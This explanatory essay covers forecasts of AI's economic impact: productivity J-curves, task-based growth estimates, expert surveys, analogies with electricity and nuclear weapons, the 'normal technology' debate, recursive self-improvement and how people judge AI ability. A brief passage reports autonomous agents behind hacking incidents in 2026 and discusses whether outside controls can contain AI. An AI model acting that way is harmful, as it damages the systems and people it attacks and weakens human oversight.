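Measured productivity can fall while firms are putting a new technology to good use. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a week. The firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign its work around new software. Weekly output drops to 90 while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten are building something valuable. When they return, the 100 workers make 120 units a week. Productivity has now risen by a third from its low point, and the gain appears to have required no investment because the redesign was never counted as one in the statistics.

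On a graph, the dip and later rise look roughly like the letter J. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) modelled this effect and applied the model to American data. After they counted hidden investments connected with computer hardware and software, the level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. In the original version of the paper (2018), four years before ChatGPT was released, they also looked at investments connected with AI and found effects that were "small but growing".

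The J-curve makes it harder to learn from disappointing productivity figures. Flat productivity may mean that firms are making investments that statisticians miss, or that the technology does not help much. Without separate evidence of those investments, people cannot tell which is true, and an enthusiast can use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing figure.

### A forecast made by multiplying three numbers

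Economists can also try to calculate the effect of AI from the bottom up, task by task. In an estimate that first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a rule that makes this very simple. If AI only makes existing tasks cheaper, the gain in productivity over ten years is roughly

share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

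The first input, about 20%, came from a study in which raters judged whether a language model with supporting software could at least halve the time a task takes. The second, 23%, came from computer vision research that compared the cost of a machine that recognises images with the wages of people doing the same work. Acemoglu applied that figure to AI in general. The third came from experiments with AI tools for writing and customer service, which implied savings of about 27% in labour costs, or roughly 15% of all costs, because labour is little more than half of the total.

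The product is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 = 0.0069, or about 0.7% over ten years. That is 0.07 percentage points a year, too little for anyone to notice. But the table shows how sensitive this result is to the three inputs.

| Inputs | Tasks exposed | Worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each | 10% | 11.5% | 7.5% | 0.09% |
| Acemoglu's, rounded | 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
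| Double each | 40% | 46% | 30% | 5.5% |

If a result is the product of three factors, doubling all three multiplies it by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If each factor could plausibly be half or double its estimated value, the highest result is 64 times the lowest.

Other economists' estimates have differed widely. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) used Acemoglu's framework with newer inputs and put the gain at 1.5% by 2035, about twice his figure. It counted a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, a different test from the one behind Acemoglu's 20%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, about 7 to 19 times Acemoglu's annual figure. Their range depended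 on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks firms can profitably automate.

All three inputs change as the uses of AI expand. The raters who produced the 20% figure were considering the language models of 2023 and software that people might soon build around them. A list made now would have to include tasks that agents can do by working for days without help. The share of tasks worth automating rises whenever the systems become cheaper or need less checking. The average saving could rise or fall. Better systems save more on each task, but the average may shrink, as Acemoglu expected, when firms move on to harder tasks. Doubling all three inputs would therefore not produce a sound forecast.

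The formula also leaves out everything AI might do besides making existing tasks cheaper. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum essay, argues that this excludes the most important ways AI could affect the economy. One may be by speeding up research and invention, which could raise growth year after year instead of giving a single boost. The mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest this is possible, but no one knows how much of the research that matters to industry resembles mathematics.

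### What economists and the public expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public about AI's effects on the US economy. About half of the AI experts worked in industry and the rest in policy. Respondents first forecast what they expected to happen, then forecast again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that this scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation or practical problems might delay its use.

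On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. The public gave the rapid scenario an 18% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 13%. The next table gives each group's median forecasts for the middle of the century. Growth is the annual average for 2045 to 2049, and participation is the percentage of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

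| Group | Growth, overall forecast | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation in 2050, overall forecast | Participation in 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The overall forecasts are close to the 2.4% that US growth had averaged over the previous five years. Even the 5.3% is far below the 30% a year that some theorists have discussed, and not much above the average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973. The economists who expected capable AI to have modest effects most often said that firms would adopt it slowly and unevenly, and many cited electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents.

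Participation would change more. It was about 62% at the time of the survey, and the economists expected it to fall by 2050 to 59.2% under slow progress, mainly because the population is ageing, and to 55% under rapid progress. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is equivalent to about 11 million of today's adults. Karger and colleagues round this to 10 million lost jobs and caution that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

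### What the forecasters disagree about

People with different growth forecasts may disagree about how good AI will be, or about what good AI would do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist, argued in 2025 that they disagreed mostly about how good AI will be. To test this, Karger and colleagues split up the variance (a measure of spread) in economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030. About 84% came from the economists' own uncertainty, since most gave wide ranges. Different views of what a given amount of AI progress would do accounted for 16.1%, and different views of how likely rapid progress was for only 0.3%.

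The 0.3% is small partly because the economists expected rapid progress to make little difference, so it is not a decisive answer to Cunningham. If one forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance and another gives it 20%, and both think it would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by 0.1 points. If both think it would add ten points, their forecasts differ by a full point. Disagreement about the probability would therefore matter a great deal among people who expect explosive growth from capable AI.

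The word "rapid" may also have hidden some disagreement about AI. If one economist imagined systems that barely met the description and another imagined systems far beyond it, any resulting gap between their growth forecasts would count as disagreement about economics. According to the study, the respondents' written reasons suggest that most had similar systems in mind, and the historical graphs in the survey may have drawn people towards past growth rates.

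Still, the result suggests that a better forecast of capabilities may not settle arguments about jobs. A separate panel gave rapid progress a higher probability in February 2026, but its economic forecasts were hardly different.

People who agree on the forecasts can still disagree on policy. The public and the economists expected similar growth, but 57% of the public supported a programme that guarantees a job to any adult who wants one, compared with 14% of the economists.

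### What the statistics can show so far

AI's measured effects on jobs and productivity were small or uncertain when Karger and colleagues reviewed them in March 2026. One American study found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline, but it was not strongly linked to whether employers had adopted generative AI. Another team found that the mix of American occupations had stayed broadly stable. Total factor productivity in the United States had grown by about 1% a year over the previous five years, which is not unusual.

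Small effects on economic growth would be hard to detect. The typical economist gave a range of 1% to 4% for average growth from 2025 to 2029, meant to have an 80% chance of containing the result. An extra 0.07 percentage points, as in Acemoglu's estimate, would be too small to notice within that range. A large effect could also be misleading at first, because gross domestic product (GDP) counts data centre construction whether or not the computers inside ever make anyone more productive.

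Adoption had barely begun in 2024, when workers used generative AI for an estimated 3.35% of their working hours. The economists expected that share to reach about 10% in 2030, or 24% if progress is rapid.

### Acting before the effects are known

Governments that wait until a technology's effects are clear may find it hard to change by then. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. Early on, a society can easily steer a technology but does not know which effects to worry about. By the time it knows, people have built their businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

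One of his examples was the car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads, a real nuisance that tar solved. Few people at the time could have foreseen suburbs where nobody can buy food without driving. A city that wants to undo them now has to move houses and shops as well as reduce driving.

How much the dilemma matters depends on how quickly people come to rely on a technology and how easily its makers can change it. Governments phased out ozone-depleting chemicals even after decades of use, because manufacturers found substitutes. An AI company can change a chatbot on its own servers overnight, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A hospital that has stopped training people to do a job without AI may need years to start again.

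Forecasts can change the outcome they predict. If a respected forecaster announces that AI will replace most accountants by 2035, fewer students will choose accountancy. Firms may then struggle to hire and buy AI systems sooner, which would help the forecast come true. But the shortage could also raise the pay of the remaining accountants and leave them with plenty of work, making the forecast look wrong. Someone scoring it in 2035 would find it hard to tell whether the forecaster had misjudged the technology or the announcement had changed the outcome.

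Governments also respond to forecasts. Many of the people Karger and colleagues surveyed thought rapid AI progress would make new policies more likely, and some thought a universal basic income would become inevitable. Their forecasts of participation therefore depend partly on guesses about how politicians will respond to such forecasts.

### How earlier technology forecasts turned out

In 2002, Richard Albright published one of a few systematic studies of how well people have predicted technology over decades. He used a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967 to arrive before the end of the century. Judges decided that fewer than half had arrived on time. If "very likely" meant a chance of at least 80%, about 80 should have. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, a much higher share than in other fields.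 Albright pointed out that the technologies underlying computers and communications had steadily become cheaper and better.

In 2013, Shannon Fye and co-authors compared technology forecasts made by different methods. Forecasts were more accurate when they covered shorter periods and when they used quantitative methods such as extending a trend. Expert judgement was better for predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were better for predicting when. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, which is evidence against the claims that technology always takes longer than people expect or always arrives sooner.

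Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti were more positive in 2018, when they judged forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 to be quite accurate overall. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were more accurate than those about weapons and other physical equipment. In all three studies, forecasters did relatively well on computing. This is mildly encouraging for AI, though much of that success came during decades of steady improvement in computer chips.

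These scores warrant some caution. Old forecasts are often vague, so judges who already know what happened have to decide what the forecaster meant. Most forecasts came without probabilities, so a safe guess earns as much credit as a bold one. Researchers can study only the forecasts that somebody wrote down and kept, and a list of predicted inventions omits important ones that nobody thought of.

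These studies mostly tested forecasts of whether a technology would exist or work by a certain date. A 1967 prediction that people would have computers at home would have counted as correct, even if the forecaster expected people to use them mainly for storing recipes.

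## What comparisons with earlier technologies support, and how they sway opinion

A forecaster who can't find a suitable class of past cases may still reason from a single case. People do this when they call AI "the new electricity" or ask for controls like those on nuclear weapons. Such comparisons are easy to remember and repeat, but speakers usually don't show that their conclusions follow from them.

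### How an argument from analogy works

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that it was reasonable to suppose other planets might support life, because they resemble the Earth in other ways. They orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses his argument to show how philosophers analyze arguments from analogy.

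The philosopher Mary Hesse compared the two cases in a table, with a row for each feature. The economist John Maynard Keynes had earlier named the different kinds of features. The positive analogy is the known similarities, such as orbiting the sun, and the negative analogy is the known differences, such as Mars's much thinner air. The neutral analogy covers features of the Earth that Mars may or may not share, which for Reid included life.

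Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy, because some similarities weaken the conclusion. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps they could live on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. Counting similarities would therefore make life on Mars seem more likely now than then. But cold makes life harder, so this added similarity counts against the conclusion.

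Hesse required an analogy's shared features to be causally connected to its conclusion. That rule would exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its crooked path and its power to melt metal. He guessed that lightning, like electricity, would be attracted to pointed metal rods. He knew of no mechanism linking the 12 properties to this attraction, but he asked for an experiment to check his guess, and he was right.

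The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a broader test in 2010. In the familiar case, the arguer must state a clear connection between the shared features and the conclusion, which can be a cause, a statistical pattern or a mathematical proof. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no known difference that would prevent it.

British courts have long reasoned in this way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger beer maker liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The maker should have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to inspect the drink. Another court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But a workman hurt by a defective crane lost his case, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. The courts treated the lift like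 the ginger beer, and not like the crane it more closely resembles, because they cared about the chance to inspect.

Even a good analogy may show only that an idea deserves investigation. In 1934 a pharmacologist noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people proved him right. The curled tails alone would not have justified prescribing it. Similarly, a resemblance between AI and nuclear weapons may justify studying AI's dangers without showing how large they are.

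### Electricity and slow diffusion

People who compare AI with electricity usually conclude that AI will take decades to transform the economy. American factories needed about 40 years to get the main benefits of electric motors, because owners first had to rebuild their factories around them. The comparison supports this conclusion only if employers also have to reorganise before they gain much from AI, and if reorganising takes them about as long.

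Organisations that adopt AI will plausibly have to reorganise. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that AI agents will not be "drop-in replacements" for workers, just as electric motors were not for steam engines. Reorganisation can also stall for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

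There is less reason to expect a 40-year delay with AI. Utilities had to build power stations and run wires to every customer, but AI reaches people through devices and networks they already have, which helps explain why chatbots spread so quickly. AI can also help organizations adapt to it by drafting new procedures and writing software to connect old systems, whereas a motor couldn't help an owner plan a new factory. But AI can't make a regulator or a trade union agree any sooner. The comparison therefore supports expecting a delay between first use and full effect, but gives little guidance on its length.

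### Nuclear weapons and treaty control

People who want international limits on AI often propose a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspection is possible because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be measured. An AI treaty would need a similar bottleneck, and the best candidate is advanced chips, since only a few companies can make them and training a leading model takes a great many.

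A finished model, however, is a computer file. Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that the key difference from nuclear technology is how fast AI spreads. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them cheaply, and treaties may be too slow to help. The nuclear comparison therefore supports controls on building the largest models more strongly than controls on models already in circulation. Governments would also face far more resistance to controls on AI than to controls on plutonium, because hospitals and schools have everyday uses for AI.

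Others draw a different lesson from the same history and call for a "Manhattan Project for AI", assuming that a wartime-style effort would succeed again. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, objected in about 2019 that physicists already understood nuclear fission when the project began in 1942, so most of the remaining work was engineering, whereas AI researchers did not understand the principles of intelligence. AI researchers also could not agree on how to recognise success, while everyone at the first bomb test could see that it had worked.

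Martin and Halina also thought that no AI project had funding close to the Manhattan Project's, which was about $30 billion in today's money. Technology companies now spend far more than that on AI every year. AI has also become much more capable, even though nobody has settled what intelligence is. A difference that seems decisive can disappear within a few years or turn out not to matter, so old lists of differences need checking as carefully as old lists of similarities.

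### The internet and light regulation

In the 1990s the US government left internet companies largely alone, and many of them flourished. Opponents of strict AI rules argue that governments should do the same with AI companies. Their argument works only if light regulation helped cause the internet companies' success and would help AI companies for the same reason.

One part of the American approach was Section 230 of a 1996 law, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. A small company hosting messages from millions of strangers could hardly have checked every message, but an AI company's own system writes the answers, and the company can test and change that system. The leading developers can afford safety tests that would have bankrupted a start-up in 1996. The comparison fits better for a small firm that builds a booking service on another company's model.

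An analogy also can't settle an argument between people who disagree about the familiar case, and people disagree about what the internet's history teaches. A parent who blames social media for a teenager's depression, for example, may think that governments waited too long and want them to act sooner on AI.

### The printing press, the Industrial Revolution and upheaval

People usually compare AI with the printing press and the Industrial Revolution to predict social upheaval. Printing made it much cheaper to copy ideas, which helped religious reformers reach people whom the Church could not easily silence. To cause upheaval in the same way, AI would have to give many people a power that established institutions had kept to themselves. But anyone with a phone could already publish to the world before ChatGPT. AI is new more because it produces text, software and advice than because it spreads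 them, so any upheaval may happen another way, such as through the loss of professional jobs.

The Industrial Revolution is a closer match for that. Machines displaced skilled workers such as handloom weavers, and British wages grew little for decades before workers shared widely in the gains. Many people find this history reassuring about the long run, but their optimism depends on displaced workers having other work to move into. Industrial machines left people nearly all the work that required thought, and AI may compete for that work too. The comparison therefore still supports a prediction of upheaval, but it gives weaker support to the prediction that workers will eventually share in the gains.

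Makrehchi is reassured by a longer list of shocks that societies eventually absorbed, including writing, the Black Death and nuclear weapons. He expects societies to govern AI's typical effects too, but allows for a small risk of something much worse. The list is less reassuring than it looks, because only societies that survive their shocks can compile one. Eighty years without a nuclear war also don't prove that deterrence will never fail.

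### The case for AI as a normal technology

The best-known defence of comparing AI with past technologies is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they accept that AI may matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. But they object to treating AI as something like a separate species that could soon become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at almost everything.

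They divide technological change into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn models into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades. AI helps or harms people only when somebody uses it, so a slow final stage would give governments time to respond. Better models would not remove the delay, because its causes lie outside the models.

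Narayanan and Kapoor therefore do not predict that AI will stop improving. Interest in their essay rose in 2025 after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, but they replied that neither a weak release nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. By that standard, the AI proofs of 2026 do not count against it, which makes the central claim hard to test in the short run. Some of their other predictions could fail sooner, such as the prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections.

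Software provides some of the best evidence for their view, because programmers have adopted AI quickly and face few regulatory barriers. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has reduced the work of writing code, but not the work of deciding what to build or delivering it. They also examined layoffs attributed to AI. Snap's chief executive cited AI when the company cut about 1,000 jobs in April 2026, but an activist investor had been demanding savings, and the cuts did not fall mainly on programmers. Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, and its chief executive said AI was not the reason.

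In September Narayanan added that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, and that these companies still need engineers. They release software somewhat faster, but he saw no clear evidence that users were better off. This is strong evidence against the idea that programmers would become unnecessary as soon as AI could write code. It is weaker evidence about the next ten years, or about jobs that involve less deciding and delivering.

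### The case that AI breaks the comparison with tools

Critics reply that electricity could not plan a factory or invent a better dynamo. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it safe through outside controls without giving it the right goals. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team says it expects progress to speed up sharply around the time AI systems automate AI research.

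Part of the critics' case is that AI agents can adapt to a company as it is, whereas a motor can't adapt to a badly arranged factory. An agent can read a company's old emails and learn its procedures, much as a new employee would. If agents become good enough at this, companies may not have to reorganise before they benefit. Narayanan's examples from software suggest that this has not happened yet.

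Agents can also fail in ways that tools do not. Autonomous agents were behind several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI from outside didn't seem particularly hard. The incidents make that less believable, though they don't show that better controls would fail.

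The rest of the case concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. On 5 November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an 11-week investigation conducted inside Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It also found that people still directed the research.

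Outsiders can't fully check these results. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Salvaggio notes that Anthropic removed from the public report the evidence METR had found most useful, shortly before offering its shares to the public. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that publishing the details would show rivals how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

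Commentators drew very different conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a simple extrapolation put full self-improvement less than a year away. Dean W. Ball, who works at OpenAI, distinguishes weak from strong recursion in his newsletter post *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more of it, as when railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its own successor, which has never happened. Ball thinks METR found weak recursion, because it measured progress on well-specified tasks and people probably did most of the specifying.

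One pair of numbers helps to show what they disagree about. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but progress only roughly doubled. They may have overestimated, or AI may have sped up only part of the work. If AI makes a share s of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/12)

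This gives 1.9 when s is about 52%. (This is an illustrative calculation, not one by METR, and it ignores limits on computing power.) If people kept doing the other 48% at the old speed, the overall speed-up could not exceed about 2.1, even with infinitely fast AI. If AI took over that 48% as well, the speed-up would reach 12. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify as a task, while his critics expect AI to take it over.

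Even full automation might not cause runaway growth. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam estimated in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model, each improvement leads to another r times as large, so the total is 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. The loop sustains itself only when r reaches 1, so a loop 5 to 10 times too weak has an r of 0.1 to 0.2 and adds only 11% to 25% to the original improvement. Naam warned that the data were poor and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. His estimate also predates METR’s report that it had seen no significant bottlenecks to further acceleration.

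Narayanan partly accepts the critics' point. In July 2026 he said his framework was correct "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement makes future impacts very different from past ones. He still doubts that self-improvement would produce superintelligence, but he thinks regulators should watch for research loops that exclude people. The history of electricity is still useful for forecasting how quickly hospitals will reorganise around AI, but it provides almost no evidence about what would happen if AI systems designed their successors, because electricity never did anything comparable.

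### Where people place AI among past technologies

Researchers can also ask people directly which past technologies AI will resemble in importance. LEAP did this with the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver created to rank technologies by their effect on society. The table shows the scale's upper levels and the average probability each group gave, in April and May 2026, that AI's impact would reach each level by 2040. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

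| Level | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower: technology of the decade, or less | Credit cards (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8: technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10: technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The experts considered the level that contains electricity the most likely, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison. But the experts also gave a 35% chance to the two levels above it. Someone who heard only that "experts compare AI with electricity" would miss this.

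The institute had asked the same question in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. About 74% of individual answers stayed within one level of the earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that. Both surveys were done before AI solved two Millennium problems in the autumn of 2026.

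The averages need careful reading because the levels are ranks, not equal units. A person who is sure of level 8 has the same average as one who gives equal chances to levels 7 and 9, although they expect different futures. The scale measures the size of AI's impact, not whether it is good. One person could choose level 9 because she expects cures for most diseases, and another because he expects a catastrophe.

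### Whether comparisons change minds

In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked people how to reduce crime in an invented city. One version of the text described crime as a beast preying on the city, and the other as a virus infecting the city. About 74% of those who read the beast version suggested more policing and punishment, compared with 56% of those who read the virus version. Hardly any of the participants thought the metaphor had influenced them. Most pointed to the crime statistics, which were the same in both versions.

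Later results were mixed. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments that added a version of the text without either metaphor, and in some of them they also asked for people's views before the reading. They found no effect of the metaphor, because reading about crime made people favour tougher enforcement whichever version they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded in 2015 with new experiments in which the effect appeared again, and argued that public opinion about the possible answers had shifted since their original study. A single word can probably sway some people on some questions, but the 18-point difference found in 2011 is not a reliable guide to the size of the effect.

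Over a year, Myra Cheng and co-authors collected more than 12,000 metaphors that Americans came up with for AI. Their 2025 paper groups these into 20 common types, including tools and thieves. During that time, the metaphors became warmer and about a third more human-like. Together with the attitudes they implied, the metaphors accounted for about a fifth of the differences in how much people trusted AI. This does not show that the metaphors caused the trust, because someone who already resents AI companies for using artists' work may call AI a thief for that reason.

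In an earlier experiment, from 2020, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues did vary the metaphor. Their 260 participants talked to what they believed was an AI assistant, though human operators wrote its replies. The researchers compared the assistant to figures who seemed more or less competent, such as a toddler or a trained professional. People who had expected less competence rated it more highly afterwards, although the operators did not know which description anyone had read. In a separate study, people were keener to try an assistant that sounded competent. Comparisons can therefore affect how people judge a chatbot they have just used. This does not show that comparing AI with nuclear weapons would make voters favour a treaty, because many voters' views about treaties are older and firmer.

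### Comparisons that reached the law

A comparison may have more influence on a judge, who often has to decide which existing rule covers a new technology. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies for AI and describes cases in which metaphors affected policy. The American armed forces spent more than a decade treating "cyberspace" as a domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space, which widened their role in computer security and contributed to the creation of US Cyber Command. In the mid-2000s, American courts hearing censorship cases tended to compare search engines with newspaper editors, whose choices about what to print have strong constitutional protection.

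Similar arguments now affect AI companies. Section 230 may partly protect a chatbot's maker when the chatbot gives a false answer if it is like a search engine, but the maker may have to pay damages if it is more like an author. In copyright cases, artists have described image generators as collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures, while defenders have compared them to an inspector who measures paintings and keeps only the measurements. Technical evidence can help here, because a court can ask experts whether a system stores copies.

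Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in war. According to Maas, each comparison has different consequences under the laws of war. These cases do not prove that the metaphor came before the conclusion it supported, because a judge who already favours one side can choose the comparison that suits it, and the American armed forces had their own reasons to want a larger role in computer security.

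The label "normal technology" has become a slogan. A review on the legal website Jotwell predicted that it might catch on as "Code is Law" did, and that people would misread it. Narayanan and Kapoor have had to explain repeatedly that "normal" does not mean mundane. They have said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have conveyed their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence.

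### A test for any comparison

Readers can test a new comparison without knowing how AI works. They can name the shared feature that is supposed to support the conclusion, look for a difference that would stop it from doing so, and then try a rival comparison.

For example, a teacher might tell parents that chatbots are like pocket calculators, which schools once feared and now accept. Both save pupils routine work. But calculators arguably did little harm because pupils still had to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can make that decision too and write out the whole answer. A parent could reply that using one is more like paying an older student to do the homework, which few people think is good for learning.

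The calculator comparison fits a pupil who uses the chatbot to check her finished essay, and the older-student comparison fits one who hands in whatever the chatbot writes. The school can find out which use is more common by asking pupils to explain their homework in class without the chatbot.

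## How people infer what AI can do from what they see it do

People who can't find a good comparison for AI can still try it themselves. A woman might ask a chatbot to plan a holiday, explain a tax form and count the people in a photograph. If it does well on the first two but miscounts the people, she has to guess how it would do on the thousands of tasks she hasn't tried. She makes similar guesses about people all the time. A job applicant who can't add up a short column of figures, for example, probably can't keep the accounts either. But she learned to guess this way from people, and it may not work for AI.

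### How much one failure should count

In *Human Learning about AI*, the economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use the term "human projection" for the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for AI. They combine it with a model from school testing in which each person or system has one level of ability, each task has one level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. In this model, able people seldom fail easy tasks and weak people seldom solve hard ones, so failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability and solving a hard one is strong evidence of high ability.

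Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. She assumes that strong systems solve 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while weak systems solve 50% and 10%. The table shows what she should believe after seeing a single result.

| Result | How often strong systems do this | How often weak systems do this | Chance that this system is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy task | 5% | 50% | 9% |
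| Fails a hard task | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Solves an easy task | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| Solves a hard task | 60% | 10% | 86% |

The first row comes from 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) = 9%. Her arithmetic is right, but the 5% is a guess based on people. If strong AI systems actually fail 20% of the tasks that people find easy, her estimate after one such failure should be 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.50) = 29%. After two failures, it would be 1% using the 5% rate and 14% using the 20% rate.

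Dreyfuss and Raux describe the degree of projection with a number λ between 0 and 1:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

A user with λ = 0 knows which tasks are hard for AI, while a user with λ = 1 judges AI difficulty entirely by what people find hard.

### Testing for human projection

To test for projection, the researchers needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did not predict how well AI would do. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The chatbot solved 82% of the problems and the adults 67%. But the chatbot failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including ones that almost every adult solved.

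Another 911 people tried the problems themselves and then predicted how ChatGPT had done. On average, they gave it about a 90% chance of solving the problems that people found easiest and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

Next, participants saw how ChatGPT had done on another problem and revised a prediction. A success raised their predictions more if the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. The estimates imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised predictions by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. For failures, the corresponding difference between easy and hard problems was about 5 points.

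Judging the chatbot by how hard a problem is for humans was a sensible guess for people who had never seen its record. It does more harm if people keep doing this after seeing plenty of evidence, and Dreyfuss and Raux ran a second experiment to test whether they do. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a person or an AI system, and learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of both.

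Finally, participants chose who should do ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones. The best plan gave the easy ones to people and the hard ones to AI, for an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 if AI did everything. Someone who projects fully can't choose this plan, because she thinks whoever is better at hard problems must also be better at easy ones.

Half the participants dealt with an AI called Morgan, whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half dealt with a "black box" that had no human features. In the Morgan group, 34% gave AI both types of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Fewer people in the Morgan group chose the best plan (55%, compared with 73% in the black-box group).

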